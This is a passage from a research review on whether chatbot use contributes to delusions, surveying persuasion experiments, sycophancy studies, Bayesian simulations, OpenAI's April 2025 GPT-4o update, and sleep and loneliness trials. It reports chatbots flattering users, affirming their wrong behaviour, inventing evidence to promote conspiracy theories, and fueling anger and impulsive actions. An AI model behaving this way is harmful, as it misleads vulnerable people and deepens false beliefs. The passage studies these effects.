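In a country of 60 million, the same estimate would add 600 cases to 18,000. That increase of about 3% is much larger than chance would explain, but changes in drug use, migration or diagnostic habits can easily move the total by as much. The loose estimate would also be hard to detect, since many of the people it includes were already ill or never became psychotic. Steady case numbers in a national register could rule out a doubling of psychosis, but not several hundred cases a year caused by chatbots.

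## Can a chatbot persuade a person into a delusion?

A doctor who suspects that a chatbot's replies deepened a patient's delusion can't rerun the conversation with different replies. Experimenters can vary the replies, but only in studies of ordinary beliefs among volunteers from the general public.

### What a short conversation can change

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with that side on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

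The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points compared with the control group, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. The two versions are about the same size and differ only in the later training OpenAI gave them, so the gap comes from what they wrote, not from the medium. The newer version also made more inaccurate claims. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

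Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of talking to it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The difference may come from the medium or from the number of claims, since nine minutes of conversation contain more claims than 200 words do, and the number of checkable claims was the best predictor of how persuasive a model was. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point on average. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots are dangerous because they adapt to each user, but even without a profile, a chatbot adapts to what the person types.

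Conspiracy theories are somewhat closer to delusions than opinions about tax or housing are. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Their result left open the possibility that the same method would work just as well to increase belief.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot could change belief in conspiracy theories among 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes. In most of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The table gives the average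 change in belief, in points.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A seventh model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. But it could still raise belief by presenting true facts without their context.

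Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below its original level. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays "chemtrails" to control people's behaviour, 99% after the first conversation, and 10% after the correction. The researchers had to correct everyone immediately, so nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

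### The distance from an opinion to a delusion

Delusions persist despite contrary evidence, so a person whose belief drops from 99% to 10% after a few minutes of rebuttal never had one. In the first experiment, the average participant's belief rose from 55 to about 69, or roughly from "maybe" to "probably". The theory was one that they already found half-plausible and that many other people believe. Only 7% of participants moved 40 points or more towards it.

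The sessions were also much shorter than the 300 hours that one father spent on the number pi. Repetition might add to the effect, or people might get bored and stop listening. We can't tell which from single-session experiments.

Greater skill at argument is unlikely to explain how a chatbot could persuade a person into a delusion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, but debaters are not known to cause psychosis in their audiences.

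These chatbots were also instructed to persuade, unlike ordinary assistants. A chatbot can persuade by supplying a claim the person had never considered, or by affirming one they brought to the conversation, as with Ms A's idea about her dead brother. A supplied claim gives the person something to check, such as a date or a document, whereas "You're onto something" does not, and it may be more welcome. The experiments on affirmation are therefore more relevant to most recorded AI-linked delusions than the experiments on argument.

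### How training on approval produces agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the training process scores them, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. Some scores can come from users clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a company that rewards approval will also reward agreement, even if it doesn't intend to.

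Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster did behave badly. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

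Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects in the imagined quarrels were larger. People also rated the affirming replies as better and were 13% more inclined to come back, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

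The experiments also varied the style of the replies and who had supposedly written them. A warm, human-like style made people feel no more in the right than a machine-like one. The supposed author made no difference either, although participants trusted a person more than an AI. This is close to Clark's replaceability test, with a human pen friend in place of the chatbot, and replies attributed to a person did just as much harm. But participants read only one reply, so the result doesn't show how a long exchange with a friend would affect them.

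The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition. When they tried neutral replies, people often read them as agreement. The one-point gap could therefore mean that affirmation made people more self-righteous, that disapproval made them less so, or both.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who had no chat, and its result is more reassuring. The 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the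 result, and 82% expected the opposite. A more flattering chatbot weakened the effect but still did not push people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn something from the rest. Advice from a flatterer can be worse than candid advice but better than none, so their findings don't necessarily contradict Cheng's. But a man who asks a chatbot whether the universe has chosen him has no facts to learn from it, unlike someone choosing between shares and bonds.

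Regular AI users were, if anything, harder to mislead in this experiment, and frequent users were also harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments. These results count against the idea that heavy use makes people gullible in general, but we can learn much less from them about the few heavy users who become ill.

### Seven affirmations

Affirmation can change a belief even in someone who reasons carefully, if she is wrong about where it comes from. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that she has found a hidden code in share prices. Her odds are 1 to 99. She asks a chatbot whether she is right, and the answer is yes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says that

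new odds = old odds × (chance of a "yes" if the idea is true) / (chance of a "yes" if it is false).

She assumes that a "yes" is twice as likely if the code is real, so her odds double to 2 to 99. She asks again the next night, and the night after. After seven affirmations the odds are

2⁷ to 99 = 128 to 99, which is a probability of 128 / 227 ≈ 56%.

She now thinks the code is probably real, and three more affirmations would take her to 91%. But if the chatbot says yes to everyone, a "yes" is certain whether or not the code exists, so the ratio is 1 / 1 = 1. She should still be at 1%, however many affirmations she gets.

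She has also counted the same opinion seven times. Even if the chatbot were an honest judge, seven answers based on the same evidence would be worth little more than one, and one answer would take her from 1% to 2%.

Real chatbots don't agree with everything. Suppose one says yes to 95% of true ideas and 90% of false ones. Each "yes" should multiply her odds by only 1.06, so she would need about 90 independent ones to reach 56%. A "no" should halve her odds, because the chatbot rejects false ideas twice as often as true ones. She should therefore give much more weight to the chatbot's rare objections than to its agreement, but a person strongly attached to an idea does roughly the reverse.

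A chatbot can also mislead people without explicitly agreeing with them, by offering only examples that fit what they already think. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule, which was any three even numbers. If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits the guess without revealing that it is too narrow. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the chatbot showed even numbers from a random list.

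The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses, and it didn't need false examples to do so. When the researchers told a version to make people feel clever, 11.8% of its users found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the praise.

### Why knowing about flattery may not help

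The woman with the share prices went wrong because she misjudged her source. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a perfect reasoner who knew about sycophancy would be safe. It simulates a user who has to decide between a true hypothesis and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and who starts by giving each a 50% chance.

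A conversation has 100 rounds. In each round:

1. The user states one of the two hypotheses. The surer she is of it, the more often she states it.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports what she has just said, and makes it up if necessary.
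4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

At first the simulated user believes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in one direction or the other. A lead of 12 reports makes her 99% sure, because 1.5¹² ≈ 130. If the first few reports happen to favour the false hypothesis, she states it more often, and the chatbot then supports it more often because it backs whatever she said last, without any plan to convince her.

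The researchers counted how often users became 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened to half of the users when every reply was. A chatbot that could select facts but not invent them did less harm, though more than an impartial one.

Chandra and colleagues then told the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She no longer assumed it was impartial, and tried to work out from its replies both how sycophantic it was and which hypothesis was true. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she soon stopped trusting the replies.

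Her difficulty is that she knows the chatbot may be flattering her, but not whether it is doing so now. Imagine that she has settled on the false hypothesis and states it in every round, and that the chatbot always flatters but never lies. It can support her whenever at least one of its two facts points her way, which happens in

1 − 0.6² = 64% of rounds.

If her hypothesis were true and the chatbot impartial, she would hear supporting facts in 60% of rounds. She would need a very long conversation to tell 64% from 60%. A chatbot that invented facts would support her every time, which is much easier to notice. This helps explain why, in the simulations, the truthful flatterer misled informed users more often than the lying one did.

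The simulated user could protect herself by ignoring the chatbot, but she would lose the real evidence in its honest replies. Listening serves her well on average, though a few users get an unlucky run of replies and become certain of something false. The simulations are therefore consistent with the results of Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants discounted flattery on average. An experiment with 1,500 people would miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

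Real users who notice the flattery don't always stop spiralling either. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. His chat transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

The simulated user has no other source of information, such as a friend or a newspaper, so even this model of pure persuasion includes an unusual pattern of use. With reliable outside sources, she would presumably form false beliefs less often.

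### The update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted that the update had flattered people and had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". A likely cause of this behavior was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it.

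For about four days, the chatbot's replies were different while the app and people's habits stayed much the same. If delusions became more common among users in those days, the change in replies would be the most likely cause.

Hospitals could not have seen a rise in delusions from the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. At Scott Alexander's strict estimate of one new case per 100,000 people a year, they would have 5,000 cases a year, or about 55 in four days. An update that doubled the risk would have added another 55, spread worldwide. Many of those people would not have reached a doctor until weeks later, when the old version was back.

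Researchers could detect far smaller effects in OpenAI's own records. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as the company later estimated, that is 350,000 people, and a 10% rise would add 35,000. To measure the update's effect, researchers would need to know which version produced each reply, how much each person had used ChatGPT in the weeks before, and whether signs of delusion appeared in the weeks after. They would have to judge those signs from the user's messages alone, because a gushing reply can make a harmless conversation look delusional. They should also look at another company's chatbot over the same days, in case something in the news was upsetting people everywhere.

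The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more flattering also changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations, which would make it harder for a study of the update to separate the effect of the chatbot's words from that of the medium. The version of GPT-4o in use before and after the update also flattered users, so the study would only compare more flattery with less. Researchers should match users on their hours of use before the update, not during it, because the added flattery may have kept people talking for longer.

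The small trial before the release may be more useful than the release. If OpenAI chose at random who got the new version, as companies normally do, the two groups would differ only by chance. If 0.07% of users show signs of illness, about 35,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a doubling. Detecting a rise to 0.08% would take about 1.2 million in each. The company measured whether people in the trial liked the update, and it could still check whether any of them became unwell.

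In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which behaved quite differently in conversation. The change could have served as a longer test if all users had had to switch. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users had become attached to GPT-4o and complained, and that OpenAI brought it back for those who paid. People could then choose their model, and those who paid to keep GPT-4o may have been unusual to begin with.

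### Can words alone make someone psychotic?

Many psychiatrists doubt that a chatbot can persuade a person into a delusion. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* describes a tradition in psychiatry that sees psychosis mainly as a change in a person's relation to themselves and the world, rather than as a collection of false beliefs. A man who feels that his thoughts belong to somebody else did not reach that conclusion through argument. If strange sensations come before the delusion, as Tausk thought, a chatbot could supply or endorse an explanation for them but couldn't produce them. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist who studies how people use AI, similarly thinks that AI can set off the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

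A related weakness of the Bayesian models is that their simulated users can always change their minds. Chandra's user, at 99% certainty, would return to near 50% after seeing a dozen more honest facts against her hypothesis than for it. Chandra and colleagues call her state delusional, but by the clinical definition she is only badly mistaken. Persuasion can explain how a belief grows, but not why it then survives all the evidence against it.

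The usual reply is that a chatbot doesn't have to create the illness, only to deepen a belief that is already forming. Where a person starts makes an enormous difference. Take the same seven affirmations, each of which the person treats as twice as likely if the idea is true:

| Belief at the start | Belief after seven affirmations |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 1% | 56% |
| 10% | 93% |

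After a week of agreement from a chatbot, someone who has never suspected the neighbours will still not suspect them, but someone in early psychosis, who already feels that something is going on, could be almost certain. This would explain why hundreds of millions of people can use a sycophantic chatbot with no obvious harm while a few get much worse. It also fits the Vanderbilt records, where doctors saw the chatbot as an amplifier far more often than as a catalyst.

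Some people may develop these delusions without an underlying psychotic illness. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told Scientific American that the 17 cases his team examined from media reports showed clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. These people look more like the participants in the experiments than patients with schizophrenia do. But the reporters may not have asked them whether they heard voices.

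Two cases make it harder to argue that a chatbot's agreement is what keeps a delusion fixed. The Danish student's delusions faded although ChatGPT had kept confirming them, and Ms A's returned largely without its encouragement. Researchers can't ethically encourage the suspicions of people in early psychosis, but they could randomly assign such people either their usual chatbot or one that questions unfounded claims, then compare how open their beliefs are to change a month later.

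## Can heavy use of a chatbot do harm whatever it says?

A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still keep people awake, replace their friends, or seem like a person. Psychiatrists know a good deal about lost sleep because they have deliberately kept people awake. Long trials of chatbots began only recently, and none of those described here measured delusions.

### Conversations that nobody ends

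A chatbot answers at any hour and, unlike a friend, never needs to sleep, so the conversation goes on until the user stops it. The user can lose sleep, and also misses the small social signal of someone else ending the conversation. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that when somebody shares a crazy idea in ordinary company, other people reject it, or at least nod politely and end the conversation.

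The evidence that endless conversation does harm is weak. In the Harvard Gazette, John Torous lists conversations of thousands of messages as a risk, because they often appear in public reports of harm. But newspapers have no reason to write about people who exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot and stay well. A trial could compare a chatbot that is always available with one that shuts off at night, but none of the trials below made that comparison.

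The privacy of chatbot conversations could do harm because nobody else hears a delusion while it is forming. People do confide in chatbots. In a four-week trial of 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, and it was high even among those who talked to a cold, formal version of the chatbot. But people in early psychosis may hide their suspicions from their families even without a chatbot, and the trial can't show whether a private conversation feeds a delusion more than one that a relative can read.

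### What lost sleep does to healthy people

Reeve, Emsley and colleagues (2017), in *Disrupting Sleep*, tested a sleep pattern close to that of someone who stays up with a chatbot. Sixty-eight healthy people aged 18 to 30 spent two weeks in the study, in random order. In one week they slept normally for three nights, and in the other they went to bed late for three nights and got up at their usual time. The researchers asked for four hours of sleep on each late night, but wrist monitors recorded about five and a quarter, compared with seven in the normal week.

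After the short nights, paranoia was 0.38 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. Hallucinatory experiences increased by 0.87 standard deviations, but hardly anyone had reported such experiences beforehand, and the average score rose only from 0.4 to 1.2. Both effects were larger in people who already had higher scores. The participants knew which week they had slept badly, and this may have influenced their answers.

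Grandiosity did not change. Three short nights seem to make healthy people anxious and suspicious, but many AI-linked delusions involve a secret mission or a great discovery, which makes them hard to explain by a few late nights. *Towards an Integrative Account of Potential Mechanisms* reports that stress accounted for 43% of the effect of sleep loss on hallucinatory experiences. A person who stays up happily with a chatbot may feel less of that stress than a volunteer who has to answer hourly text messages to prove that he is awake.

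In *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, 3,755 British students with insomnia received either online therapy for it or their usual care. After ten weeks, the therapy had greatly improved their sleep and reduced paranoia by 0.19 standard deviations and hallucinations by 0.24. Because the researchers assigned the therapy at random, the students' paranoia can't explain why one group slept better. Bad sleep therefore contributes to these experiences, though the effect is small.

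Much longer periods without sleep can produce actual delusions. Waters, Chiu and colleagues (2018), in *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis*, reviewed 21 studies in which 760 healthy people stayed awake for between one night and eleven. Many of the studies are old, because ethics committees no longer allow such long experiments. The symptoms appeared in much the same order each time:

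| Time awake | Typical new symptoms |
|---|---|
| 24 to 48 hours | Distorted vision, anxiety, irritability, feeling detached from oneself |
| 48 to 90 hours | Complex hallucinations, disordered thinking |
| From 72 hours | Delusions |
| From about five days | A state that resembles acute psychosis |

Some of these delusions were grandiose. One man imagined he was on secret missions for the president. Most people recovered after sleeping, but a few stayed confused, manic or deluded for days or weeks, and two of them turned out to have a history of mental illness. Only nine of the 21 studies reported delusions, and the volunteers were also under great stress.

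A man who talks to a chatbot until four every morning for three weeks is much closer to Reeve's volunteers than to people who have not slept for three days. If he is healthy, we would expect him to become somewhat more suspicious and to have an occasional strange perception, but sleep loss alone would be a poor explanation for a full delusion unless he had stopped going to bed altogether.

### Sleep and mania

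People with bipolar disorder, who have periods of depression and of mania, can react to much smaller losses of sleep. Some direct evidence comes from a treatment for bipolar depression that keeps patients awake for about 36 hours, which often lifts the depression, at least briefly. *Effectiveness of Sleep Deprivation in Treating Acute Bipolar Depression as Augmentation Strategy* (Ramirez-Mahaluf, Rozas-Serri and colleagues, 2020) reviewed trials in which patients did this one to three times. Of 211 patients, 9 (about 4%) then developed mania or its milder form, hypomania.

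We can't attribute all nine cases to the lost sleep, because bipolar patients also become manic without losing sleep. None of the 17 patients who received only medication became manic, but a group that small would have no cases about half the time even if the true rate were 4%. *Sleep and psychiatric disorders* gives the rate of mania after treatment with sleep deprivation as 5 to 10%, similar to the rate with antidepressants.

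Some people are much more sensitive to lost sleep than others. *Sleep and Postpartum Psychosis* describes interviews with 870 mothers who had bipolar disorder. A quarter said that lost sleep triggered their episodes, and these women had more than twice the odds of having had a psychosis after childbirth as the rest. However, the women were recalling past episodes, and someone who becomes manic after a sleepless week may blame the lack of sleep when it was the first sign of the mania.

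That difficulty applies to almost every report of a person who stayed up late using a chatbot and then became psychotic. *Is SARS-CoV-2 a Risk Factor of Bipolar Disorder?* reports that 77% of people with bipolar disorder notice disturbed sleep before a full manic episode. As an episode begins, a woman who no longer feels tired at three in the morning may open ChatGPT because she has nothing else to do.

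Long conversations that begin as a symptom of mania could still make it worse. *Vulnerability to bipolar disorder is linked to sleep and sleepiness* describes a vicious cycle in which too little sleep leads to restless, excited behaviour, and that behaviour leads to even less sleep. It also reports that treating insomnia between episodes reduced relapses into mania, which would be hard to explain if bad sleep were only a symptom. A chatbot that keeps the woman talking until dawn could make the cycle worse even if it didn't start it.

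People with no previous diagnosis can also become manic after losing sleep. In 1987 Thomas Wehr and colleagues described four patients who became manic or hypomanic after losing one to several nights of sleep, and their histories ranged from bipolar disorder to no previous diagnosis. So someone with no reason to think he was at risk could have a first episode after weeks of using a chatbot at night. But lost sleep can't explain every case. Pierre's patient Ms A had lost a great deal of sleep, whereas the Danish student's smartwatch showed about eight hours a night.

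### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes: text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and engaging voice. They also assigned each person to one of three types of conversation, making nine groups, all using GPT-4o. Some people could talk about anything, some had a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some had an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

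The study measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The table gives the main results from the first version of the paper (March 2025), adjusted for participants' starting scores. A dash means the researchers reported no significant difference.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Time with people | Dependence | Problematic use |
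|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | Yes | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between the groups are tiny for a loneliness scale that runs from 1 to 4 and a dependence scale that runs from 1 to 5. They are also less trustworthy than a randomised trial would normally make them, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long people talked, which the mode itself affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text only averaged 4.4. Six minutes a day is therefore typical for someone with the engaging voice, but a text user who spends that long is unusually keen. If keen users are lonelier, text users will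 look lonelier than voice users with the same number of minutes, even if the mode affects nobody's loneliness.

The study did not randomly assign how long people talked, so the last row of the table is a correlation. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week will probably become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Loneliness fell very slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the drop might have been due to the season.

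The trial also shows how hard it is to change the mode without changing the words. The researchers created the two voices partly with written instructions to the model, which changed the content of its replies. Their software judged 47% of text replies to be empathetic, but only 29% of replies in the neutral voice. The model ignored a user's boundaries in 14% of its messages in the engaging voice, compared with 3% in text. The results in the table point against Torous's suspicion that voice is riskier than text, but the advantages of voice disappeared among people who talked for longer each day. With longer use, the neutral voice was associated with less time spent with other people and more problematic use than text was. The trial can't settle the question, because people chose how long to talk and the content differed between modes.

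The trial also provides little evidence about heavy use. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The researchers did not record the time of day, so they could not say whether the longest conversations took place during the day or late at night.

### Loneliness and lost company

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to a randomised test of how the amount of use affects people. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. Their mood and general well-being did not change.

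The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended, though nearly a third of the participants had dropped out by then. As in the Facebook experiments, participants knew which group they were in and had agreed to give up the product for a modest $40 a week.

This experiment is probably the best evidence that chatbots can affect people whatever the replies say. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for practical purposes. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. A correct, unflattering answer about a recipe replaces a call to a relative just as well as a flattering one does. The experiment took away the replies along with the use, so it can't strictly separate their effects, but sycophancy about recipes seems unlikely to make anyone lonely.

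People who had used ChatGPT for more time each day before the experiment benefited no more than light users, which doesn't fit a simple dose effect. Those who had held an account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people.

Studies of companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, have so far produced less clear results. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so loneliness could have led people to become more involved with the chatbot.

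Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. This result does not rule out harm from using a companion for hours, because ten minutes leaves plenty of time for friends.

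Even if chatbots do make people lonelier, a rise in loneliness of a tenth of a standard deviation is far from psychosis. Isolation is more likely to matter for the few people who lose nearly all human company, because then nobody is left to object to a strange belief. Doctors usually understand folie à deux this way. For chatbots, the evidence that isolation helps delusions form still comes from individual cases, in which people may have withdrawn because they were already ill.

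### Treating a machine as a person

People responded socially to computers long before computers could hold a real conversation. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning whatever a person typed into a question. His secretary knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum later wrote that even a short time with a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. By the clinical definition he was wrong, since a person can want privacy with a machine without believing anything false about it. But ELIZA made hardly any claims, so its users were reacting to being answered rather than to an argument.

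Stanford researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass tested this tendency in experiments collected in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different computer did, as though they were being polite to it, but they denied that they would ever do this. Reeves and Nass concluded that people apply social habits to machines automatically. This helps explain how someone could grow attached to a chatbot, but being polite to a machine out of habit doesn't require believing that it has feelings.

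Memory might turn the habit into a belief, because a chatbot that remembers your mother's operation seems to know you. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving a random half of their participants a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations. People noticed the memory, and it made AI seem more conscious, by 4.5 points out of 100, and the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend. It had no effect on their emotional or social health, and hardly any on how attached they became.

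The chatbot's manner had a larger effect. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it act more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user. The versions that acted this way raised participants' ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points and their belief that it is conscious by 5 points, though most still thought it wasn't. A single conversation did not change that belief, which suggests that repeated contact matters.

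But the warmer versions expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences, which this report counts as content. So a chatbot seems to come across as a person more because of its words than because of its memory, and the medium contributes by repeating those words every day.

A chatbot's effects may also depend on the user. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who wanted company more saw Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported greater effects on their relationships. The trial didn't assign people to see the chatbot as more or less humanlike, so this is a correlation.

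### Why most heavy users stay well

Long use of a chatbot does not endanger everyone. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many of them for hours a day, but even Alexander's loose estimate is only one AI-linked case per 10,000 people a year. If long use were enough to cause delusions, they would be common among heavy users such as programmers. This is the strongest objection to blaming the medium alone.

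It doesn't defeat the idea that long use endangers a few. Suppose that one heavy user in 1,000 has a particular vulnerability, and that heavy use makes one in 100 of these people psychotic each year. The rate among all heavy users would be

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 a year,

which is the same as Alexander's strict estimate, and 99.9% of heavy users would come to no harm however long they talked. Trials of ordinary volunteers could not detect such an effect. Even if everyone in a trial the size of Fang's were a heavy user, the researchers would have to run it about 1,300 times before they could expect one case.

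Medicine has examples of causes that leave most people unaffected. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, a review of drugs that can cause mania, describes a trial in which healthy men took large doses of testosterone. Of the 50 who reached the full dose, 42 showed minimal effects, six became mildly hypomanic and two became markedly hypomanic. Nothing the researchers had measured beforehand distinguished the men who reacted from those who did not. Another trial of the same dose found no significant effect on mood, so the numbers are uncertain.

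This reply would also work for almost any other explanation. Most users would be unharmed if only a few people were susceptible to a chatbot's flattery, or if the few who became ill were about to do so anyway. To support the medium account in particular, researchers would have to say in advance who is vulnerable, and to what. People whose earlier manias followed lost sleep are the obvious candidates. If the account is right, they should relapse more often when they use a chatbot at night, even one that questions every strange idea.

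People who are vulnerable to sleep loss would be just as much at risk from a newborn baby, a night shift or a video game that kept them awake. A chatbot adds to their risk only if they would otherwise have been asleep, so someone who talks to one all night instead of playing a video game all night loses no extra sleep.

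## What happens when a chatbot's replies and long use combine?

Most people who became deluded during heavy chatbot use received affirming replies over many hours of conversation. The persuasion experiments gave volunteers only a few minutes of replies, and the trials of regular use measured loneliness rather than delusions, so neither can show the combined effect. The closest evidence comes from simulations and from the conversations of people who say they were harmed.

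### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey, journalists referred others, and several came through the Human Line Project, a support group that Chandra and colleagues say has documented almost 300 cases. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

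After reading samples of the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes. Each is a yes-or-no question about a message, such as whether the user endorses a delusion or the chatbot claims to have feelings. There were too many messages to code by hand, so the researchers used a Google language model. The model read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fit from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 counted as a yes, though some codes required at least 9.

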